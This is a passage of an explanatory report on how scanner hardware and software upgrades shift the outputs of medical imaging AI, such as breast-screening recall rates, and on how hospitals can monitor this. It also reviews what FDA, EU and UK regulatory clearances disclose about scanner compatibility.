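| | Software 1.7 | Software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
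| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| Threshold Kheiron then chose for Mia | 0.2712 | 0.4319 |

The team estimates that the rise was about threefold. With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia recalled 13.0% of the women in the test set and flagged 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found. The first reader recalled 5.4% of the women and flagged 86.1% of those cancers. Mia's recall rate still varied between machines, from 11.9% to 15.5%.

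### Why the upgrade dates matter

The service upgraded the four machines at different times, and recall on each one rose at its own upgrade. Machines still running version 1.7 served as a comparison group, because a change in the local population would have affected them too. If the service had upgraded every machine on the same day, the jump could have come from anything else that changed around then, such as the group of women invited or the image archive.

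The human reader's results also barely changed, so the women's breasts probably didn't suddenly look more suspicious. The dates can't rule out other changes engineers may have made during the same visits, such as adjusting the detector. Nobody imaged the same women with both versions, so the study can't show which change in the software mattered. Sharper images are one possible cause. When Roschewitz and colleagues simulated a processing update that sharpened mammograms, the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted abruptly.

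### Google's trial in London

A similar problem appeared when Google tried its mammography AI in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial at 12 sites run by two London screening services. The AI read 9,266 new examinations between November 2023 and February 2024, but its results did not affect anyone's care.

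The team had set a threshold for each service using images from about 2016. After roughly two weeks, the AI was recalling far more women than the first human reader, so the team raised the threshold.

| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

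The aim was to keep the AI within two percentage points of the first reader. The new threshold achieved this at the first service but left a gap of 5.3 points at the second. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images, so the AI's ranking had not worsened here either.

Kelly and colleagues blame newer machines, human readers who had become more specific, and a different mix of cases. The change in the readers can't have raised the AI's recall rate, because the AI doesn't use their decisions. It could only have widened the gap between the AI's recall rate and theirs.

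The best evidence that the machines contributed to the rise in recalls comes from the team's separate study of 115,973 older examinations. The AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Aberdeen, and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. However, the two models were used on different women, and the team did not measure how much each possible cause contributed to the rise in the live trial, so a change in the patients could explain part of it.

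### Upgrades to CT, MRI and ultrasound

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at the Mayo Clinic that failed to produce any result because of new CT scanners. The tool outlines arteries in the neck and at the base of the brain, and its developers had trained it on images from conventional CT detectors. The clinic then introduced photon-counting scanners, which register individual X-ray photons and can produce finer images.

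Staff reported the failures one by one, and each looked like a separate problem until an annual review showed that many came from the new scanners. Large images and thin slices, which the new scanners often produced, caused the failures. Some jobs ran for over an hour before stopping. When the tool failed, specialists had to outline the arteries from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes. The clinic stopped sending the tool images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and began developing a new model.

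An upgrade can also hide the progression of a disease. *Brain MRI detects early-stage alterations and disease progression in Friedreich ataxia* (2023) followed people with an inherited disease that damages the cerebellum. The measured volume of the cerebellum fell by 0.7% a year when both scans came from the same scanner, but rose by 1.3% a year when there was an upgrade between scans. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, a large American project, treats every software upgrade as a new scanner to avoid mixing data from before and after the upgrade. According to *Harmonized diffusion MRI data and white matter measures*, the study therefore had 45 "scanners" at 21 sites.

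Upgrades don't always make AI worse. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* (2025) tested breast cancer models on ultrasound measurements of tissue stiffness. After an update to the imaging software, two models performed better and another performed worse.

### Tracking scores by machine

Hospitals often learn about problems with AI from complaints, occasional audits or reports of harm, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026). A hospital can monitor more systematically by recording every score and decision along with the scanner, its software version and the protocol. It can then compare each scanner's recent results with that scanner's baseline from a period when the AI was known to work well.

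A control chart is a simple way to do this. It plots the share of cases flagged each month and marks limits, usually three standard deviations on either side of the baseline. The Aberdeen machines averaged about 310 examinations a month each. If 10% of the women examined on one machine are normally flagged, the standard deviation of its monthly rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 310), or 1.7 percentage points, so the limits are about 5% and 15%. A jump to 24% would fall outside the limits in the first month, but a rise to 13% usually would not.

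The number of examinations needed to detect a rise from a known rate p₀ to a new rate p₁ is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 allows a false alarm in 5% of checks, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 10% to 13%, n = (1.96 × 0.300 + 0.84 × 0.336)² / 0.03², or about 840.

| Rise on one machine | Data the hospital tracks | Examinations needed | Time at Aberdeen's volume |
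|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 13% | That machine alone | 840 | 2.7 months |
| 10% to 13% | All five machines together | 19,900 | 13 months |
| 10% to 30% | That machine alone | 24 | 2 days |

Pooling the machines is so slow because a rise to 13% on one of five lifts the overall rate only to 10.6%.

Even 840 examinations is an optimistic estimate, because with five machines and monthly checks, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a year. The control chart's stricter limits would raise the requirement to about 1,550 examinations, or five months. Recall also varies for reasons other than chance. Kelly and colleagues found that both human and AI results varied widely from week to week, and Mia's monthly rate in Aberdeen had reached 13.2% before any upgrade.

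Comparing the scores themselves can be faster because it uses information from every case, not just those near the threshold. If scores follow a normal distribution and all shift by the same amount, a change that raises recall from 10% to 13% moves the average by 0.155 standard deviations, which takes about 330 examinations to detect. Detecting a fall in sensitivity would take far longer, since 840 screening examinations in Aberdeen would include only about seven cancers.

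### Checking headers and pixels

A hospital can also check the images for changes before enough results accumulate. Cook and colleagues receive an alert when a new scanner model appears in the image headers or a setting moves outside its previous range. They also count how often each tool runs. One MRI tool's weekly count fell to zero because the routing software did not recognise the new name of a scan series.

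Headers may not record changes in reconstruction, as Soliman's phantom scans showed, so the pixels need checking too. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* tested a way to do this. A general-purpose network turns each image into a set of features, and a statistical test checks whether the new images' features differ from those of a reference set by more than chance would explain.

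With 250 mammography examinations, monitoring the output of a breast density model detected only 25% of simulated changes in the mix of scanners, while monitoring image features detected at least 80% with every trained network tested. Monitoring the output was better at detecting changes in disease rate, so a hospital has good reason to monitor both the output and the image features.

### Reference cases and re-testing

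Rerunning the AI on stored reference images checks the AI and the software that prepares its input, but not the scanner, because the images date from before the upgrade. To check the scanner, the hospital needs new images of a phantom or a person.

Routine scanner checks can miss changes that affect an AI's output. In *Prospective Clinical Feasibility Study for MRI-Only Brain Radiotherapy* (2022), a neural network converted MRI images into synthetic CT images for planning treatment. After the hospital upgraded the MRI scanner, the synthetic CT images changed slightly, with faint bright streaks in the upper part of the brain, although monthly checks of geometric distortion were stable before and after the upgrade. Phantom tests should include the AI's output as well as the scanner's usual measurements.

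Pathology laboratories can compare scanners most directly, because they can scan the same glass slide on both the old scanner and the new one. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* (2026) recommends full revalidation for a new scanner model. For an upgrade within the same model, it suggests a smaller test that checks both the colours of a reference slide and the AI's results. What happened in Aberdeen is a good reason to always check the AI's results, since a software upgrade on one model of machine there roughly tripled the AI's recall rate while the human reader's results barely changed.

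In radiology, a hospital could reprocess saved raw mammograms with the new software, or reconstruct stored CT data with both the old and new methods. If it has no raw data, it can run the AI silently on new patients after the upgrade until it has enough results to check the threshold. If the rules on changing a cleared product allow it, the hospital could then set a threshold for each software version, much as Blum and colleagues did for each device.

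### The American practice parameter

In May 2026, the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved guidance on using imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends acceptance testing, in which a hospital evaluates a product on its own images. The images should cover a variety of manufacturers, machine models, protocols and levels of image quality, and the hospital should decide beforehand what performance is acceptable.

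Once a product is installed, the guidance calls for continuous monitoring of accuracy, calibration, drift and results in different patient groups. Hospitals should also decide who can take a product offline. Medical physicists are responsible for assessing how changes in hardware or protocol affect the AI.

The guidance is voluntary and leaves each hospital to set the numbers. Its acceptance testing section covers a product's initial evaluation, so a hospital following it would need its own rule for re-testing after a scanner upgrade. It also defines drift as a gradual decline in performance, which doesn't describe a sudden jump like Aberdeen's. A formal accreditation programme may follow, and the ACR's council is expected to approve it in spring 2027, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*.

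The guidance encourages hospitals to join a registry such as the American College of Radiology's Assess-AI. According to the registry's *Assess-AI FAQs*, each hospital submits AI results, radiology reports with identifying details removed, patient demographics and examination details, including the equipment, protocol and software version. A language model extracts the relevant finding from each report, such as whether the radiologist saw bleeding in the brain. The registry then calculates how often the AI and the radiologist agree and compares that rate with other hospitals' rates.

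Agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because the radiologist can be wrong or influenced by the AI, and the language model can misread the report. The registry also covers a limited range of tasks. The American College of Radiology lists uses such as brain bleeds, collapsed lungs and breast density, but not breast cancer or lung nodules.

### Finding the cause of a change

Soliman argues that programmes like Assess-AI can show that an AI's performance has changed but not whether the images caused it. He is right about monitoring outputs alone, because a higher recall rate could mean a new scanner or more disease. Adding header data helps more than he allows, since the Aberdeen team found the upgrade through headers. But his argument holds when the header doesn't record the change, or when the patients change at the same time.

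Pixel checks don't fully solve the problem either. The method in the dataset shift study estimates the new disease rate from the AI's scores, adjusts the reference set to match, and compares the image features again. If the difference disappears, the change in disease rate explains it. If it remains, either the machines or the patients' other characteristics have changed, and determining which requires further information.

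The cause affects what the hospital should do. *PRIME 2.0* (2025), a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises finding the precise cause of a decline before modifying a model, and repeating all the pre-installation tests afterwards. Kelly's team could safely adjust the threshold first because the trial was silent, but in routine screening, the same adjustment could hide real cancers if the cause is unknown.

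A hospital with several scanners can more easily tell whether an upgrade affects the AI's scores if it upgrades one scanner first and leaves the others unchanged for a few weeks. If scores shift only on the upgraded scanner, and its patients remain similar to the others', the upgrade is the likely cause.

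## What regulatory clearances say about scanners

A hospital that buys an AI product, or upgrades a scanner that supplies the product's images, needs to know which scanners the product works with. For products sold in the United States, some of this information is public. Most imaging AI there goes through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The FDA then publishes the maker's summary of its evidence.

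### How a clearance limits the images

Every clearance includes an intended use, a short statement of what the product does, for which patients and with which images. For software that detects and characterises disease, US rules also require the labelling to describe compatible imaging hardware and protocols, and to summarise test results by relevant factors, such as imaging equipment. The test data must include enough cases from important groups to estimate performance in each. Innolitics' *Saige-Dx (3.1.0)* (2024), a consultancy's page about a mammography product, reproduces these requirements.

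Makers vary widely in how specifically they state which scanners and images their software accepts. The intended use of MammoScreen 4, which the FDA cleared in 2025, mentions only "compatible" mammography systems, according to Innolitics (2025). Innolitics also quotes a much narrower description of Allix5, which estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer. That description names two Hologic models and excludes synthetic 2D images, which software computes from a 3D scan.

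DeepFoqus-Accelerate reconstructs brain MRI images from shortened scans. According to its intended use, also on Innolitics, it works with Siemens and GE scanners, field strengths of 1.5 and 3 tesla, and three types of sequence. BrainInsight, cleared in 2022, measures brain structures on "low-field MR images", which come from a single 0.064-tesla scanner, the Hyperfine Swoop (Innolitics, 2022). In 2021, the FDA authorised Paige Prostate, a program that detects cancer on pathology slides, for use with slides from one Philips scanner.

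Some products check the limits automatically. BriefCase-Triage, a CT product from Aidoc, accepts only images whose header data match preset criteria, according to its 2026 FDA summary. Such a filter can reject slices that are too thick but can't detect a change that the header doesn't record, such as the switch in reconstruction method in Soliman's phantom scans.

### What "compatible" can mean

A compatibility claim may mean only that the software can read a machine's files, that the maker tested some cases from that machine, or that the maker measured accuracy on it separately, at the threshold hospitals will use. The difference matters because software can run normally and still give unsuitable scores. In the Swiss screening study, which excluded 4,256 examinations because of an incompatible device, ProFound AI processed the Philips images normally but scored them much lower than the others.

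The FDA's (2024) summary for Transpara 2.1.0 lists 2D mammography machines from Hologic, GE, Philips, Siemens and Fujifilm as compatible. Transpara's developer, ScreenPoint, tested it on 10,207 examinations from seven EU countries and the United States, including 1,350 with cancer. The AUC was 0.960 for 2D mammograms and 0.955 for tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of thin slices through the breast.

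ScreenPoint also compared results by ethnicity, age, breast density and type of tumour, but the summary has no such comparison by manufacturer. A hospital with Philips machines can tell that the test included Philips images, but not how many or how well the software did on them. The list of manufacturers is shorter for a newer feature that compares a mammogram with earlier ones, and it doesn't include Philips or Fujifilm.

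The list of equipment makers can be even longer for chest X-ray software. For Annalise Enterprise, which moves suspected urgent cases up the radiologist's queue, the FDA (2025) summary names ten in a test set of 3,252 cases, but its accuracy figures all combine the ten makers. The summary is more specific about patient positioning, warning that results for spinal fractures may differ in patients lying on their backs, because the developer tested that function only on upright patients.

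BriefCase-Triage flags 11 urgent conditions on body CT. Aidoc tested it on 280 scans per condition, with slices between 0.5 and 5 mm thick from four manufacturers. The criteria for including scans don't mention the reconstruction kernel, although the kernel mattered far more than slice thickness in Mao's nodule study. The clearance summary gives the number of scans by manufacturer and by slice thickness but doesn't break down accuracy by either.

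Those groups would be too small to give precise figures anyway. The test for diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel, included 47 Siemens scans. About half of the scans in that test showed the disease, so perhaps 24 of the Siemens scans did. Even if the software found all 24, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 86% to 100%.

### A summary that separates thick and thin slices

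The most useful of these summaries, which the FDA published in 2026, is for another version of Annalise Enterprise that looks for recent strokes on brain CT. The developer tested 977 cases with slices up to 1.5 mm thick and 1,050 with slices between 1.5 and 5 mm, and reported several thresholds for each group.

| Slice thickness | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 mm | 0.091 | 86.1% | 91.4% |
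| 1.5–5 mm | 0.091 | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| 1.5–5 mm | 0.120 | 78.1% | 91.9% |

At the same threshold, the software wrongly flagged 8.6% of patients without a stroke when given thin slices and 15.6% when given thick ones. Raising the threshold for thick slices brings false alarms back down, but the software then misses more strokes. A hospital can use these figures to decide whether to send the thin or thick series. It can't compare scanner makes this way, because the summary lists four manufacturers but doesn't give separate results for each.

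GBrain MRI is software that measures bright spots on brain MRI scans. Innolitics' *GBrain MRI* (2025) reports that the software met its accuracy criteria across scanner manufacturers and field strengths. This is stronger evidence than a list of compatible scanners, though a hospital would still want accuracy figures for its own scanners.

### What reviews of cleared products have counted

Many products have little public clinical evidence of any kind. RAPS (2025) describes a review of 903 AI devices, about three quarters of them for radiology. Clinical performance studies were available for 505 (55.9%) when the FDA cleared them. At most 505 devices could therefore have reported clinical results by scanner, and the true number is probably much lower, because a study can pool results from all its scanners, as the Transpara and Annalise summaries do.

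An older review looked more directly at what makers disclose. Mihir Khunte of Brown University and colleagues found that few cleared imaging algorithms came with key details of their studies, such as patient demographics or machine specifications, according to Allegretto, in *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?*

The 510(k) standard partly explains these gaps, because it requires equivalence to an earlier product. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a researcher named Ordóñez calls clearance "the beginning of due diligence, not the end". Ordóñez advises buyers to ask whether the patients in the validation study resemble their own, a question that also applies to the scanners.

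### Adding a manufacturer

A maker can add a scanner by filing a new submission, as DeepHealth has done repeatedly with its mammography software. The FDA first cleared the software for Hologic machines in 2022 and later extended the clearance to GE's Pristina, as AuntMinnie's *FDA clears DeepHealth SmartMammo AI algorithm* reports. In June 2026 the agency cleared a version of Saige-Dx that also supports Siemens. That submission took 196 days from receipt to decision, according to the dates in FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). It also added a comparison with earlier mammograms, so the Siemens images alone may not account for the time.

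DeepHealth tested Saige-Dx on 2,425 examinations, 509 of them from Siemens machines, according to the FDA (2026) summary. The main requirement was that adding the Siemens images should not meaningfully lower the overall AUC. This is a weak test of performance on Siemens images, because the other 79% of the examinations largely determine the result.

In the earlier made-up screening programme, adding 0.5 to every score more than doubled the share of healthy women flagged. If that shift affected only Siemens machines, and they produced 21% of the images in each group, the pooled AUC would fall only from 0.921 to 0.917. Worse ranking on Siemens images would also be hard to see in the pooled AUC. If the AUC on those images alone dropped to 0.80 because the two groups' average scores moved closer together, the pooled AUC would still be about 0.90.

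DeepHealth also compared manufacturers in a secondary analysis and found similar trends, which makes a large failure less likely, but the summary gives no figures for individual manufacturers. The summary still discloses more than ScreenPoint did when it added Fujifilm to Transpara in 2019. Innolitics notes that the public document for that clearance gave only qualitative statements, such as "a similar performance is achieved" for Fujifilm.

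### Changes agreed in advance

A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the product, and then carry out the planned changes without a new submission for each. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects.

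A maker could, for example, commit to supporting another manufacturer's scanners once its software reached a stated sensitivity and specificity on a stated number of images from them. The plan covers only the changes it describes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new submission.

Few products have such plans so far. Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* found them in 10% of that year's AI clearances. A recent example is Siemens' syngo.CT Coronary Cockpit, which the FDA (2026) cleared with an authorised plan in June. The database entry confirms that the plan exists but doesn't describe it, so a hospital would have to ask Siemens whether the plan covers new scanners.

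### European and British rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires a product's instructions to identify the equipment it can safely work with and any known restrictions. But it requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk devices, so for most imaging AI, a European hospital has to ask the maker for the kind of information that the FDA publishes.

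The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will apply to AI-enabled medical devices from 2 August 2028, later than planned, according to Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Lawmakers adopted the amendment that delayed them on 29 June 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Device makers will have to meet them alongside the Medical Device Regulation, although industry groups had asked for a single set of rules, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

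These requirements include training and test data that suit the setting where the product will operate. Hospitals will also have to make sure, as far as they control the input data, that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the product's purpose, which could plausibly include the choice of CT series or processing settings. The requirements may still change. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, written before the amendment passed, describes a separate proposal that would take medical devices out of the Act's high-risk category.

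Great Britain has its own device regulations, but its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency also accepts many products with the EU's CE mark. In 2021 the agency, the FDA and Health Canada jointly issued principles for developing medical AI, which include using representative test sets. Much of what is known about scanners in British practice comes from the screening studies in Aberdeen and London.

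### Who is responsible after an upgrade

In Aberdeen, the software on the mammography machines changed while the AI stayed the same. In its letter to DeepHealth, the FDA reminds the company to review, approve and document changes to its own device, even when they don't need a new submission. An update that another company makes to a hospital's scanner would not obviously trigger that duty, so neither company could end up checking how the update affects the AI.

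The compatibility claim may not prompt a new test either. If it specifies only the manufacturer, Hologic, then a Hologic machine is still covered after any upgrade. Even the narrow description of Allix5 lists the Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Aberdeen, without a software version.

Only the hospital is sure to know both that the scanner has changed and that an AI product depends on it. Under the American College of Radiology's voluntary guidance, the hospital's medical physicists would assess the effect. But the hospital may need the AI's maker to correct any problem, so its contracts should require the scanner company to announce processing changes and the AI company to help with re-testing. Some clearances already allow adjustment. Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage has a default threshold and four alternatives for each condition, although Aidoc chose the alternatives to favour sensitivity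 or specificity, not to compensate for scanner differences.

### Broad claims and narrow claims

Narrow claims protect patients from software that nobody has tested on their hospital's machine. They also exclude hospitals whose equipment is old or uncommon, even if the software would work well there. Women examined on machines not made by Hologic can't yet use Allix5, which Clairity sells as Clairity Breast. The company hopes to extend it to other machines, according to AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction*.

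Testing every machine thoroughly would be expensive. To measure a sensitivity of about 85% to within five percentage points on one model of machine, an AI maker needs about 196 cancers. Testing all seven mammography models in the British audit would take 1,372 cancers, slightly more than in Transpara's entire test set. Each model also had at least three processing versions or settings in use, and testing three per model would take more than 4,100 cancers. A rule requiring such tests could therefore restrict products to the most common machines and favour the largest AI companies.

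Checking for shifted scores is much easier because it doesn't require known cancers. With 300 ordinary screening examinations from one machine, a maker could measure a flagging rate of 10% to within about 3.4 percentage points. That would have been enough to reveal the jump in Aberdeen or the low rate on the Swiss Philips machine. The check would not detect that the AI had become worse at ranking cancers above normal examinations if the flagging rate stayed the same. A maker could still support many machines on this basis if it told hospitals which had separate accuracy results and which had only the simpler check.
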